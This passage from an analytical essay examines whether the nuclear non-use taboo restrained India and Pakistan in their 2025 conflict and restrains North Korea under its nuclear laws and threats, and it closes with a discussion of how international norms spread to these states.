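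### The meeting that Pakistan announced and then denied

At 7.30 a.m. Pakistan time on 10 May, Reuters reported, citing the army, that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. By 10.30 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, was saying that no meeting had been scheduled. Yusuf and Zeb write that Sharif called a meeting and then cancelled it.

Munir and Rubio spoke at around 8 a.m. or a little earlier. Clary thinks Pakistan probably dropped the meeting to give the ceasefire talks more time, and that the announcement of the meeting may have prompted the crucial call. If so, the announcement was a catalytic threat that worked within an hour or two. But Rubio had been making calls for days, and Vance had telephoned Modi the previous evening, so Washington already had reason to act.

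In 2025 Pakistan's government withdrew the announcement of a National Command Authority meeting within about three hours, much as a spokesman had explained away the foreign secretary's remark about "any weapon" in 1999. In 2019, by contrast, the army had drawn attention to a meeting of the same body, which then took place. Pakistan evidently saw some disadvantage in appearing to reach for nuclear weapons once a ceasefire was possible. It may have been concerned about its reputation with the Americans, or it may equally have feared that India would take the meeting seriously and strike again.

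### The Indus treaty and the economic threshold

India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty came closer than the air strikes to meeting one of the four conditions Kidwai listed in 2002, the economic strangulation of Pakistan. The 1960 treaty gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan the three western ones. It had survived every earlier war and crisis. An Indian minister had suggested scrapping it in 2002, but this time India suspended it and Indian officials threatened to deprive Pakistan of water.

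Pakistan's National Security Committee replied that any attempt to stop or divert the water would be an act of war, which it would answer with force "across the complete spectrum of National Power". Clary dates this warning to 24 April and Yusuf and Zeb to 7 May. The wording echoes full-spectrum deterrence and leaves room for nuclear weapons without mentioning them. Yusuf and Zeb, who follow Pakistani signals closely, call the nuclear reference tangential.

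The committee also tied its threat to stopping or diverting the rivers, and India had done neither by suspending the treaty. A state can lose a treaty's protection in a day, but cutting off enough water to cripple its economy would take much longer. Because the loss would be gradual, there would be no obvious moment at which it justified a nuclear strike. The episode suggests that Pakistan reads its economic threshold narrowly when an adversary approaches it, but it does not show what Pakistan would do if its fields dried up.

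### Trump's claim and the "noise" argument

Within days of the ceasefire, Trump announced that his administration had stopped what "could have been a bad nuclear war". In his 2026 State of the Union address he went further, saying the conflict "would have been a nuclear war" without American efforts. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, argues that he had a point, because the fighting was the most serious between two nuclear powers in decades. The severity of the fighting is evidence that the conflict was dangerous, but it does not show that nuclear war would otherwise have followed.

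Clary found that the conflict involved less overt nuclear signalling than many earlier crises between the two countries, and that nuclear war was not imminent. Sood goes further and writes that neither side made nuclear threats or gestures, apart from the confusion over the National Command Authority. His account carries some weight because, as an Indian diplomat, he had an obvious reason to portray Pakistan as reckless.

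Yusuf and Zeb reach the same conclusion from the Pakistani side and extend their argument about "noise" in the 2001–02 standoff to all five crises they studied. They prefer to call these crises "in a nuclearized environment" rather than nuclear crises. They think provocative nuclear talk has declined with each crisis since 1998, perhaps because both governments have grown confident that deterrence holds.

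The decline is less smooth than Yusuf and Zeb suggest, since Pakistan publicised a National Command Authority meeting in 2019 but made no comparable gesture after the Indian raid of 2016. A larger weakness is that their argument relies on what governments say in public. If American agencies did see a change in Pakistan's arsenal on 9 May, the most important signal of the conflict was one they could not count. They also assume that a government can tell which signals are noise, but one that has just lost several air defence radars may not be able to.

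These accounts are still more persuasive than Trump's. He had an interest in making the danger look as large as possible, and he has offered no evidence that either government was preparing to use nuclear weapons. American diplomacy probably did shorten the fighting and so removed whatever nuclear risk another night of strikes would have brought, though nobody can say how large that risk was.

### Norm, fear or a distant threshold

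Pakistan's own policy is almost enough to explain why it did not use nuclear weapons. Kidwai had spoken of using them if Pakistan lost a large part of its territory or armed forces, and neither happened. India seized no land. Its army made no preparations for an invasion, its navy manoeuvred without firing, and the air bases it bombed could soon operate again. Satellite images taken the day after India cratered a runway at Sargodha already showed repairs. Pakistan faced no tank advance that it might have used its battlefield nuclear missiles to stop. It could also tell its people that it had won, because it had shot down Indian jets. Even a Pakistani government with no moral objection to nuclear weapons would have had no reason to use them in those four days.

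Fear better explains India's conduct, or at least the limits it set on the conventional war. McClafferty notes that India took care not to position its land forces for an attack across the international border, which would have crossed a Pakistani red line. As at Kargil, India was holding back from a ground invasion. It had no use for a nuclear weapon against militant camps and runways that its missiles could already hit.

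The interviews support the same conclusion. One retired Indian officer was confident that deterrence would keep the Nur Khan strike from leading to nuclear war, because "if you go nuclear it is going to affect both sides equally badly". In McClafferty's explanation, a shared fear of nuclear war gives each side some confidence that the other will not force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation. Mediators, military hotlines and stories of victory for the public at home then help both sides to stop. Neither explanation includes a belief that using the bomb would be wrong. However, the interviews were about escalation, and people asked why a conflict stopped where it did may not think to mention a moral rule that nobody had come close to breaking.

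The norm's influence is harder to see. India described its first strikes as "focused, measured, and non-escalatory", and Pakistan quickly denied that its nuclear command authority had met. Both governments wanted to appear responsible, above all to foreign powers. This is at most instrumental observance of the norm, because governments that only wanted American support could have behaved the same way. Fear of nuclear use also helped to bring Washington back into the crisis after Vance had dismissed it but, as in 2002, that fear need not have been moral.

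### "Nuclear blackmail" and the new rockets

On 12 May Modi told Indians that India had only paused the operation. He said India would answer any future terrorist attack on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", and would treat governments that sponsor terrorists no differently from the terrorists. Sood reads this as a warning that India may attack Pakistan's armed forces from the start next time.

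Sood found almost no nuclear threats in the conflict, so "blackmail" was a strange word for Modi to use. Modi probably meant Pakistan's general policy of using its arsenal to discourage Indian retaliation. The word draws on some of the taboo's moral force because it treats nuclear threats as illegitimate. But Modi used it to justify further conventional war, and a leader who dismisses Pakistan's threats as blackmail may also discount a real one.

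Pakistan rejected the idea of a "new normal". Its foreign ministry said on 16 May that its counterstrikes had reinforced deterrence, but its spending suggests it was less satisfied than that statement implied. Bommakanti (2026) writes in *Post Sindoor* that Pakistan's leaders have concluded they need more conventional strength against India, and the new Army Rocket Force Command is the clearest sign of this. Pakistan's Fatah missiles left no visible damage on Indian bases in 2025, so it has reason to want more and better missiles.

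Indians have presented this build-up as an admission of failure. *Pakistan's nuclear deterrence promises under scrutiny as conventional military build-up rises* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, relays a report that calls the promise of full-spectrum deterrence "both false and misleading". The criticism is partly fair, because Pakistan said its nuclear weapons would deter aggression at every level and India then bombed its air bases. The policy's defenders can still reply that India did not send in its army.

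### Will the next conflict go further?

Most people who have studied the 2025 conflict expect the next one to be worse. One of McClafferty's interviewees said the next conflict "will not start from zero" but from where the two countries stopped on 10 May. The Foreign Affairs article reports that military planners on both sides spent the following year working out how to strike faster, farther and in greater volume. It quotes India's army chief, Upendra Dwivedi, warning Pakistan to avoid provocations if it wanted to "remain on the world map", and Pakistan's military promising to hit "the farthest reaches of the Indian territory".

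There are some grounds for a more hopeful view. Clary expects future crises to become more severe, but he also thinks the losses of 2025 will make both governments more careful for a while. Both stopped fighting when they could have continued. The Foreign Affairs article acknowledges that deliberate nuclear use is less likely in a war fought with precise missiles than in a ground war, because Pakistan would not face an Indian tank advance. It treats inadvertent use as the greater concern, as new weapons reach new kinds of targets. In 2022 India launched a BrahMos missile by accident in peacetime. Pakistan could have taken the same mistake on the night of 9 May 2025 for the start of a larger attack.

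McClafferty uses a scheme by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia McDonald to explain the direction of events. The scheme sorts nuclear crises by how strongly each side is tempted to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders struggle to control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak temptation to use nuclear weapons first** | Stability–instability | Brinkmanship |
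| **Strong temptation to use nuclear weapons first** | Staircase | Firestorm |

McClafferty classifies the 2025 conflict as a stability–instability crisis, but thinks India and Pakistan may be moving toward brinkmanship. In a brinkmanship crisis, neither side wants to use nuclear weapons, and the danger comes from accidents and misread signals. Many Pakistani experts dislike the stability–instability label because their country's policy is meant to convince India that conventional fighting is not safe.

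That disagreement may be the most dangerous legacy of the conflict. India believes it proved that it can strike Pakistan hard without setting off a nuclear war, while Pakistan believes it proved that India cannot do so without suffering for it. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) compares the military histories and expert volumes each country has since produced and argues that the differences between these accounts matter for what could happen next. Governments that have told their voters they won will find it hard to do less in the next conflict.

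Commentary in late 2026 was no calmer. An Indian columnist wrote in Hindustan Times' *India needs a new deterrence doctrine* (2026) that Pakistan was apparently willing to risk another such operation. In October, Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world’s likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026) warned of growing overconfidence across the region. Hindustan Times' *Pakistan’s military build-up and the strategic test facing India* (2026) argued in November that India still had the military advantage but would have to work to keep it. Later that month, in Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026), Munir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations during the 2001–02 standoff, accused India of creating conditions that could trigger another conflict.

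If India begins the next conflict by attacking Pakistan's armed forces, it will start closer to Kidwai's military threshold than it came in 2025. Pakistan has never said how many aircraft, radars or bases make up "a large part" of its forces, and its generals might have to decide that while under missile attack.

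## North Korea's nuclear laws and threats

North Korea has written into law the conditions under which it would use nuclear weapons, which Pakistan has never spelled out. The law allows nuclear strikes during a conventional war, before a war has started, and automatically if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command. North Korean officials have also threatened nuclear attack more bluntly than Indians or Pakistanis usually do. Yet North Korea has never used a nuclear weapon, so it keeps the tradition of non-use while openly rejecting the taboo. Its restraint is easy to explain, because it has fought no major war since it acquired the bomb and the United States could destroy its government in reply to a nuclear attack.

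### From treaty member to nuclear arsenal

In the early 1990s, when North Korea still belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze production. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, the only member to do so, and exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five more tests followed, the last and most powerful in September 2017.

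Outsiders can only estimate the size of North Korea's arsenal. Kristensen and Korda base their estimates mainly on the missiles and other launchers they can observe and on how much plutonium and enriched uranium a state has probably made. SIPRI estimated that North Korea had 60 assembled warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, and enough material for up to 90, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea estimated to possess up to 50 nuclear weapons* gives the institute's 2023 estimate as no more than 30.

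Other estimates are higher. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country has 60 to 100 weapons and can produce enough material for another 7 to 18 a year. In August 2026 South Korea's defence minister cited private researchers' estimate of 80 to 120, which the government could not confirm, according to The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea's Kim calls for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons*. The estimates may differ partly because some count finished warheads and others count the material for them. If North Korea kept producing material at Han's rates and turned all of it into weapons, it would have about 120 to 260 by mid-2035.

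### A pledge that shrank as the arsenal grew

Six days before the 2006 nuclear test, North Korea's foreign ministry promised unconditionally that the country would "never use nuclear weapons first". In *Formation and Evolution of Kim Jong Un's "Nuclear Doctrine"*, a history of the country's declared policy up to 2016, Kurata sees some logic in such a promise for a new nuclear power, because it can discourage a stronger enemy from attacking while the new power builds up its forces. The promise also required North Korea to give up nothing, since it had no proven means of delivering a nuclear weapon.

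North Korea did not repeat the pledge when it tested again in 2009. On 1 April 2013, after a third test, its parliament passed a law that allowed Kim Jong Un, the country's leader since 2011, to use nuclear weapons "to repel invasion or attack from a hostile nuclear weapons state". Kurata points out that the law did not require the invader to have used nuclear weapons. It therefore allowed a nuclear reply to a conventional American invasion.

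In the 2013 law, North Korea also promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them, unless they joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking it. The recognised nuclear powers give members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty similar assurances. Kurata traces North Korea's version to a 2010 memorandum in which its foreign ministry responded to President Obama's review of American nuclear policy. North Korea had left the treaty but was still copying the language of the nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. The assurance was worth little to South Korea, which would almost certainly fight alongside the United States.

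Kim and his government repeatedly changed their statements about striking first in 2016. In January, after a fourth nuclear test, the government said it would not use nuclear weapons first as long as hostile forces did not encroach on its sovereignty. In March, as the United States and South Korea began military exercises, Kim told his army to adopt pre-emptive attack "in every aspect", and said that the United States was not the only country with the right to a pre-emptive nuclear strike. At a party congress in May he again promised not to strike first, unless aggressors "with nukes" encroached on the country's sovereignty. By late June he was calling for a greater capability for pre-emptive nuclear attack.

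Kurata reads the May statement as a partial return to the 2006 pledge, because Kim seemed to say he would use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack. But its wording could also describe the United States simply as a country that has nuclear weapons, whether or not it uses them. In either case, Kim dropped the promise in March, revived it in May and undercut it in June, so it is poor evidence that he thought first use was wrong.

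The law of September 2022 replaced the 2013 law. It kept the assurance to non-nuclear states, with a similar exception, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*. But it dropped a clause on nuclear disarmament and a passage on how American threats had forced North Korea to arm. In APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, the South Korean scholar Jun Bong-geun suggests that the government no longer felt it had to justify its weapons.

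Specialists disagree about how much the 2022 law changed. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* calls it a remarkable departure that lowered the threshold for nuclear use. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, thinks the central tenets had stayed the same since 2013. Davenport is right that North Korea had already claimed a right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, but the new law also allows it to use them when it expects an attack, or to gain the advantage in a war. Davenport also doubts that a law passed by a largely symbolic parliament would constrain Kim, so the law is better evidence of what he wants his enemies to believe than of what he would do.

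The German broadcaster DW reported that North Korea's parliament wrote the policy of building up nuclear forces into the constitution in September 2023. Parliament revised the constitution again in March 2026. South Korea released the text in May, and North Korea posted it online on 10 November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). The new version calls the country a "responsible nuclear weapons state" and formally gives Kim command of its nuclear forces. It also removes the goal of reunification and treats South Korea as a foreign country. For decades North Korea had described South Koreans as part of its own nation, which was hard to reconcile with its threats to destroy their cities, and the revision removes that inconsistency.

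### The 2022 law's five conditions

The table lists the conditions as CSIS summarises them, with examples of the first use each would permit.

| Condition for nuclear use | Examples of first use it would allow |
|---|---|
| 1. An attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction has happened or is imminent | A reply to a chemical attack, or a strike on an enemy that seems about to launch |
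| 2. A nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command has happened or is imminent | A reply to a conventional missile aimed at Kim |
| 3. A lethal military attack on important strategic targets has happened or is imminent | A reply to the conventional bombing of a missile base |
| 4. Military operations make it unavoidable, to keep a war from expanding or to seize the initiative | A strike at almost any stage of a conventional war |
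| 5. A catastrophic crisis threatens the existence of the state and the safety of the people | A strike to avoid defeat |

All five of the law's conditions allow North Korea to use nuclear weapons first. A nuclear strike under the law would be consistent with a no-first-use pledge only if North Korea were responding to a nuclear attack that had already taken place.

Like North Korea, India reserves the right to answer a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's officials also speak of using them if the state's existence is at stake. North Korea's fourth condition goes further than India's doctrine or Kidwai's four thresholds because it does not require a particular attack, loss or danger. North Korea could invoke it simply because a nuclear strike would help it win. The taboo's distinction between nuclear and other weapons is largely missing from this condition.

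Jun thinks the fifth condition is vague enough that it could cover a crisis with political or economic causes inside North Korea. It is hard to see how a nuclear strike would put down an uprising, but Kim might want to warn other countries against taking advantage of one.

North Korea's conditions for using nuclear weapons include an "imminent" attack, which adds a risk of misjudgement. *North Korea's Doctrine of Nuclear Preemption* (Watanabe, 2024), a commentary from Japan's defence ministry research institute, finds that the conditions closely resemble those in Russia's 2020 nuclear policy, except that Russia's apply once an attack has taken place. Watanabe concludes that North Korea claims a right to start a war with nuclear weapons, whereas Russia claims a right to escalate one. Both are first use in the ordinary sense, but pre-emption depends on a government's guess about what its enemy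 is about to do. North Korea has a weak early-warning system and would have to distinguish an American exercise from preparations for an invasion.

Watanabe doubts that North Korea expects to pre-empt an attack, because having nuclear weapons does not make it easier to tell whether an attack is coming. On this reading, the doctrine is meant to make threats believable. North Korea's conventional forces are too weak for a threat of invasion to frighten South Korea, but a threat to start a war with nuclear strikes might.

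### What happens if Kim cannot give the order

South Korea has published plans for destroying North Korean missiles before launch, known as Kill Chain, and for striking the North's leadership in retaliation. North Korea's 2022 law responds to these plans. It requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system. This applies even if the attack is not nuclear and Kim is still alive.

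Nobody outside North Korea knows how this would work. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, the South Korean defence analyst Lee Sangkyu compared it with Russia's Perimeter, a system built to send launch orders to surviving missiles after a strike has disabled the leadership. Lee thought it might go too far to say the law gives anyone besides Kim Jong Un authority to use the weapons. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the American specialist Ankit Panda suggested that a senior official might take over the decision if Kim were killed.

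The 2026 constitution makes Panda's interpretation more likely, because Article 89 allows Kim to delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the state's nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this the first North Korean mention of delegation, and suggests that Kim saw a danger in being the only person who could order a launch. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article probably just makes public a wartime plan that had existed for years. Article 89 only permits delegation. The automatic strike comes from the 2022 law, though some news reports, such as Bulin's *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, placed it in the constitution.

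Under these arrangements, a norm would have little chance to prevent a nuclear strike. Truman and Eisenhower could hesitate because the decision was still theirs to make during a crisis. Under the North Korean plan, Kim would have decided long before, and an officer with moral doubts would have to disobey him. If South Korea had attacked with conventional missiles, the officer would carry out the first use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

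The plan also depends on keeping weapons ready. Jun notes that the 2022 law requires nuclear forces to be able to launch on order in any circumstances, a higher state of alert than most small nuclear powers keep. India and Pakistan have mostly stored their warheads apart from their missiles. North Korea may not do what its law requires, and the Institute for the Study of War points out that delegation conflicts with Kim's wish for absolute control of his army.

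### What the threats said and what the forces did

North Korea's threats are hard to interpret, so the table compares some of the best known with what its armed forces were doing at about the same time. The wording of the 2013 and 2016 threats comes from Kurata, and the wording of those from 2022 to 2024 comes from Watanabe.

| Date | Threat | Stated condition | Forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | A "preemptive nuclear attack" on the aggressors' strongholds | The United States is about to start a nuclear war | Field artillery put on its highest alert |
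| March 2016 | An attack by all means, including nuclear weapons | Enemies destroy "even a single tree" in North Korea | Repeated missile tests, several of them failures |
| July 2017 | A blow at the heart of the United States with a "nuclear hammer" | Any sign of an American attempt to remove Kim | First intercontinental missile tests, then the largest nuclear test |
| April 2022 | Destruction of South Korea's army and of major targets in Seoul | South Korea strikes first | Tests of short-range missiles, and drills for nuclear strikes later that year |
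| December 2023 to January 2024 | Subjugation of the South and an end to its existence as a state | War or another emergency | Continued growth of the arsenal |
| November 2026 | Denial of North Korea's nuclear status would be "an open declaration of war" | Any such denial | More production of nuclear material |

North Korea's threats in 2013 followed new United Nations sanctions. According to Kurata, state media had avoided combining the words "nuclear" and "preemptive" until 6 March that year. The change in military readiness that North Korea declared involved conventional artillery, and the threats ended without North Korea attacking anyone.

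In August 2017, after President Trump had threatened "fire and fury", North Korea's army published a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near the American island of Guam. Kim then said he would watch American behaviour a little longer. The army never carried out the plan, though it did fire missiles over Japan. In September the foreign minister suggested that North Korea might explode a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, but it did not do so. There is no public evidence that North Korea prepared nuclear warheads for use in 2013 or 2017. But its weapons improved in 2017, and by November it had tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland.

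Nearly all the threats were conditional on an American or South Korean attack, as deterrent threats usually are. This makes them less reckless than they sound, though North Korea also claims a right of pre-emption, which weakens the condition because North Korea itself decides when an attack is coming. Some conditions cannot have been meant literally. In November 2026 Kim described denying that North Korea is a legitimate nuclear-weapon state as a "declaration of war", but the United States and South Korea have been denying it for two decades.

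Since 2022 North Korea has backed its threats with more training and equipment. State media announced in October 2022 that missile units had practised nuclear strikes on South Korean airfields, ports and command posts. Han writes that such drills have since become normal and that they rehearse authenticating orders and handling warheads in wartime. The drills show that the army treats nuclear attack as a military task, but not that Kim would order one.

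On 25 November 2026 Kim toured nuclear production sites, including a newly built plant, and told officials to focus on using tactical nuclear weapons "across multiple domains for different missions". He presumably meant putting them on more kinds of land, sea and air launchers. He did not announce a plan to fire them. Inquisitr's *Kim Jong-un calls for tactical nuclear weapons use 'across multiple domains'* (2026) reported that he justified the instruction partly by citing North Korea's border with "the most dangerous enemy state", apparently South Korea. Six months earlier he had ordered more long-range artillery for that border, from which it could reach Seoul and the American headquarters in South Korea.

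These weapons have much the same purpose as Pakistan's battlefield missiles. But Pakistan says it would fire at troops who had invaded, whereas North Korea rehearses attacks on bases well behind South Korea's front line. Watanabe thinks striking military targets first would let Kim hold South Korean cities hostage and demand concessions. North Korean officials have also directed some statements at South Korean civilians. In 2022 Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, publicly wondered why South Koreans put up with a government that endangered them, and said Seoul had not been a target under the previous president.

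There is little sign that North Korea's threats have made South Koreans more compliant, if that was their aim. Jun describes a heated debate in South Korea about whether the country should acquire its own nuclear weapons or bring American ones back. The threats may therefore do more damage to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to the record of non-use.

### The attacks of 2010

North Korea has killed South Koreans since it acquired the bomb. On 26 March 2010 the South Korean warship Cheonan sank near the disputed sea border, and 46 sailors died. A South Korean-led investigation with foreign experts concluded that a North Korean torpedo sank the ship, which North Korea denies. On 23 November North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians, after South Korean forces there held a firing exercise in waters the North claims. South Korea fired back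 at the batteries. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that the United States had talked South Korea out of a larger retaliation involving aircraft.

According to the stability–instability paradox, North Korea could make these attacks because its bomb would discourage a full-scale response. But in 2010 it had tested only two devices and had not shown that it could deliver one. It could already devastate Seoul with conventional artillery, which was reason enough for South Korea to be careful. It had also carried out similar attacks long before it had a nuclear weapon. Its commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968, and its agents killed several South Korean ministers with a bomb in Rangoon in 1983 and blew up an airliner with 115 people on board in 1987.

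North Korea's arsenal has grown from a handful of weapons to 60 or more since the sinking of the Cheonan in 2010, but no later attack has killed as many South Koreans. If nuclear weapons had made North Korea bolder, its attacks should have become deadlier over that period. Perhaps South Korea's promises after 2010 to hit back harder had some effect.

The attacks provide little evidence about the norm, because a nuclear weapon would have been no use to North Korea in either case. It chose the targets and stopped when it wanted to, and neither clash threatened its territory or government.

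### Fear of retaliation and the lack of a test

A nuclear attack on South Korea would probably end Kim's rule. After the 2022 law, American and South Korean officials promised an "overwhelming and decisive response" to any nuclear attack. In 2023 the South Korean military warned that nuclear use would end the regime, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Specifies 'Nuclear Force' in Constitution*. Kurata agrees. Chinese and Indian leaders could imagine a limited nuclear war that their governments would survive, but Kim could not, because North Korea is too small and its enemies are too strong.

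North Korea has also had no occasion to use a nuclear weapon. Its last major war ended with the 1953 armistice, half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006. No crisis since then has brought an invasion, a collapsing front or an attack on its leader. A government that saw nothing wrong with using nuclear weapons would have behaved the same way.

Deterrence explains the available evidence on North Korea's doctrine and readiness better than belief in the norm does. The law leaves first use open wherever it might help and requires weapons to be ready at all times. No record of what Kim says in private is available. He has not accepted a military loss to avoid using the bomb, and he has never faced an enemy that could not retaliate. Perhaps the most revealing evidence is that North Korea weakened its 2006 pledge as soon as it had weapons that could make a threat of first use credible.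 A government that believed first use was wrong would have kept the pledge as its arsenal grew.

India maintained its no-first-use pledge as its arsenal grew, but it expects to beat Pakistan in a conventional war, whereas North Korea expects to lose one to the United States and South Korea. These expectations explain the difference in their policies without assuming that Indian leaders are more moral than Kim.

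North Korea might still observe the norm out of self-interest. China is its most important economic partner, and Kim could expect to lose Chinese support if he used a nuclear weapon without being attacked. This motive is plausible, but there is no record of Kim considering it, and fear of American retaliation would also lead him to hold back. Western governments have even less to offer or withhold. Kim said in 2022 that he would not give up his weapons for relief from sanctions, even if they lasted a hundred years.

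The most dangerous case is a war in which Kim believes he is about to lose power or be killed. Fear of retaliation and concern for foreign opinion would then restrain him much less, since he would expect to lose everything anyway. Kurata compares this to Israel's "Samson option", the idea that a state facing destruction would use nuclear weapons to destroy its enemies too. Only a belief that using the bomb is wrong could still restrain Kim. Nothing in his laws or statements suggests that he holds this belief, and the 2022 law requires a nuclear strike in this situation.

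Kim, like Pakistan's generals, has reason to exaggerate his willingness to use the bomb, so his threats are not reliable evidence of what he believes. They do show that he thinks he gains more by appearing willing to break the norm than by appearing to respect it.

### The claim to be a "responsible nuclear weapons state"

North Korea nevertheless calls itself responsible. Its 2022 law declares that the country opposes all war, including nuclear war, according to *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022), a notice from the state news agency KCNA. The law also promises safe storage and forbids sharing weapons, technology or weapons-grade material with other countries. A member of parliament praised the law's "transparent, consistent and standard character".

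These are recognisable standards of conduct, and some would be valuable if the country kept them. Davenport points out that North Korea has helped other states with illicit nuclear work and missiles. Enemies can also learn something about what to avoid from the published conditions for nuclear use, though a clause that allows nuclear strikes to seize the initiative in a war makes those conditions less informative.

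North Korea defines nuclear responsibility in terms of how a state guards its weapons and whether it passes them on. This definition doesn't include a promise not to use them first, which is central to the taboo, and the 2022 law dropped the earlier clause on disarmament. Kim seems to want the standing of the recognised nuclear powers, most of which also reserve the right to strike first. He claimed the same right in 2016, when he said that pre-emptive nuclear attack was not an American monopoly.

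The claim also has a practical purpose. In March 2026 Kim said that his adversaries could choose between confrontation and peaceful coexistence. Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026) reports that, at a party congress the month before, he had left room for talks with the Trump administration but wanted Washington to stop demanding disarmament as a precondition. North Korea would be in a better position to ask for that if other countries accepted it as a normal nuclear power.

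North Korean officials also appeal to the norm when they accuse others of breaking it. In early November 2026 they denounced American and South Korean exercises as rehearsals for a nuclear attack (Chung 2026, *North Korea slams US-ROK drills, accusing allies of rehearsing nuclear use*). They evidently expected some listeners to find such rehearsals shocking, although North Korean state media had publicised nuclear strike drills against the South for four years.

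## How a norm reaches states that did not make it

India campaigned against nuclear use for decades before it had a bomb, so it helped create the norm it later had to follow. Pakistan and North Korea mostly met the norm as something other governments expected of them. Such an expectation can take hold through beliefs at home, a government's wish for status, foreign pressure and rewards, law, or the experience of crises. How it takes hold suggests what could make the restraint fail. A government that holds back to win trade or recognition may abandon its restraint once it has them or gives up hope of getting them.

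### How norms spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a life cycle in which a norm emerges, spreads and finally becomes something nobody debates. Campaigners begin by persuading a few governments that a common practice is wrong. Once about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm, others tend to follow quickly, even without domestic pressure. Campaigners for women's suffrage won over 20 countries between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more followed in the next 20 years.

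In this fast-spreading stage, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade, governments that accept the norm press the rest to follow through praise, criticism, sanctions and rewards. The others give in because they want legitimacy or want to belong, or because their leaders want to think well of themselves. States insecure about their international standing can be expected to adopt new norms most eagerly, which fits India after its 1998 tests.

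The one-third threshold is less useful for nuclear weapons, because only nine states could break the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for this with the idea of a critical state, one without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose. In the campaign to ban land mines, a country that neither made nor used mines was not critical. By the same test, every nuclear-armed state is critical, because any one of them could end the tradition of non-use, however many other governments supported it.

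No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so foreign governments have also had only tests, arsenals and threats to object to. Most of the pressure on India, Pakistan and North Korea has therefore been based on the norm against having nuclear weapons, which is separate from the norm against using them.

Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how governments justify their actions, which they treat separately from the actions themselves. For example, the United States needed to explain why it kept land mines in South Korea only because it recognised a growing norm against them. By this measure, India, Pakistan and North Korea all recognise the norm against using nuclear weapons. Pakistan took back hints of nuclear use in 1999 and 2025, and North Korea calls itself a responsible nuclear state. But a government can recognise a norm simply by knowing that others will disapprove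 if it breaks it.

| Route | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at home | A long moral debate, with several leaders averse to the bomb | Few critics, and little influence on the army | No sign of it |
| Desire for status | Strong, and largely satisfied | Mainly a wish to look better than India | Wants acceptance of its weapons |
| Pressure and reward | Short-lived sanctions, then the 2008 deal | Short-lived sanctions, then American aid | Long sanctions and few rewards |
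| Law | General laws of war apply; rejects a specific ban | Same as India | General laws of war apply; its own law allows first use |
| Learning from crises | Some restraint, but more confidence in conventional strikes | Some restraint, but a firmer rule of hitting back | Hardly tested |
| Place in the life cycle | In the cascade, with some leaders further along | Early in the cascade | Uses the language without accepting the rule |

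### Belief and status

Of the three states, India has gone furthest through the norm life cycle. In her Stimson Center essay, Tannenwald judges that Nehru and perhaps Manmohan Singh internalised the taboo, while other Indian leaders observed it because they thought powerful states cared about it. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect politicians to stop arguing about a fully internalised norm, yet Indian defence ministers have publicly questioned no first use. That policy is a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, though, and a minister could want more freedom to threaten nuclear use while still finding it abhorrent.

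Pakistan had no equivalent of Nehru. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, its prime minister in the 1970s, spoke proudly of the nuclear programme, and later governments encouraged scholars to defend it. Tannenwald reports that the US Navy study's chapter on Pakistan found few experts outside government who discussed whether moral concerns should limit nuclear use. The chapter also found "no visceral fear of nuclear war" there. She adds that a Pakistani nuclear attack on India would kill many Indian Muslims, which might inhibit Pakistani leaders. That is plausible, but there is no record of the generals considering it, and heavy conventional bombing would raise the same worry.

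Finnemore and Sikkink point out that professional training can teach people a norm. This may be the most important route in Pakistan, where the army controls the weapons and voters have little influence over the army. If officers learned early in their careers that nuclear weapons were unfit for war, the norm could survive a change of government. But Pakistan has given its army a battlefield nuclear missile, and units that prepare to use it are likely to learn that nuclear weapons are fit for war.

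Status works differently for North Korea. Restraint helped India win acceptance, but Kim mainly wants other countries to stop asking him to disarm, and he could achieve that by building an arsenal too large to remove, whether or not anyone admired his conduct.

### Sanctions and the 2008 US–India deal

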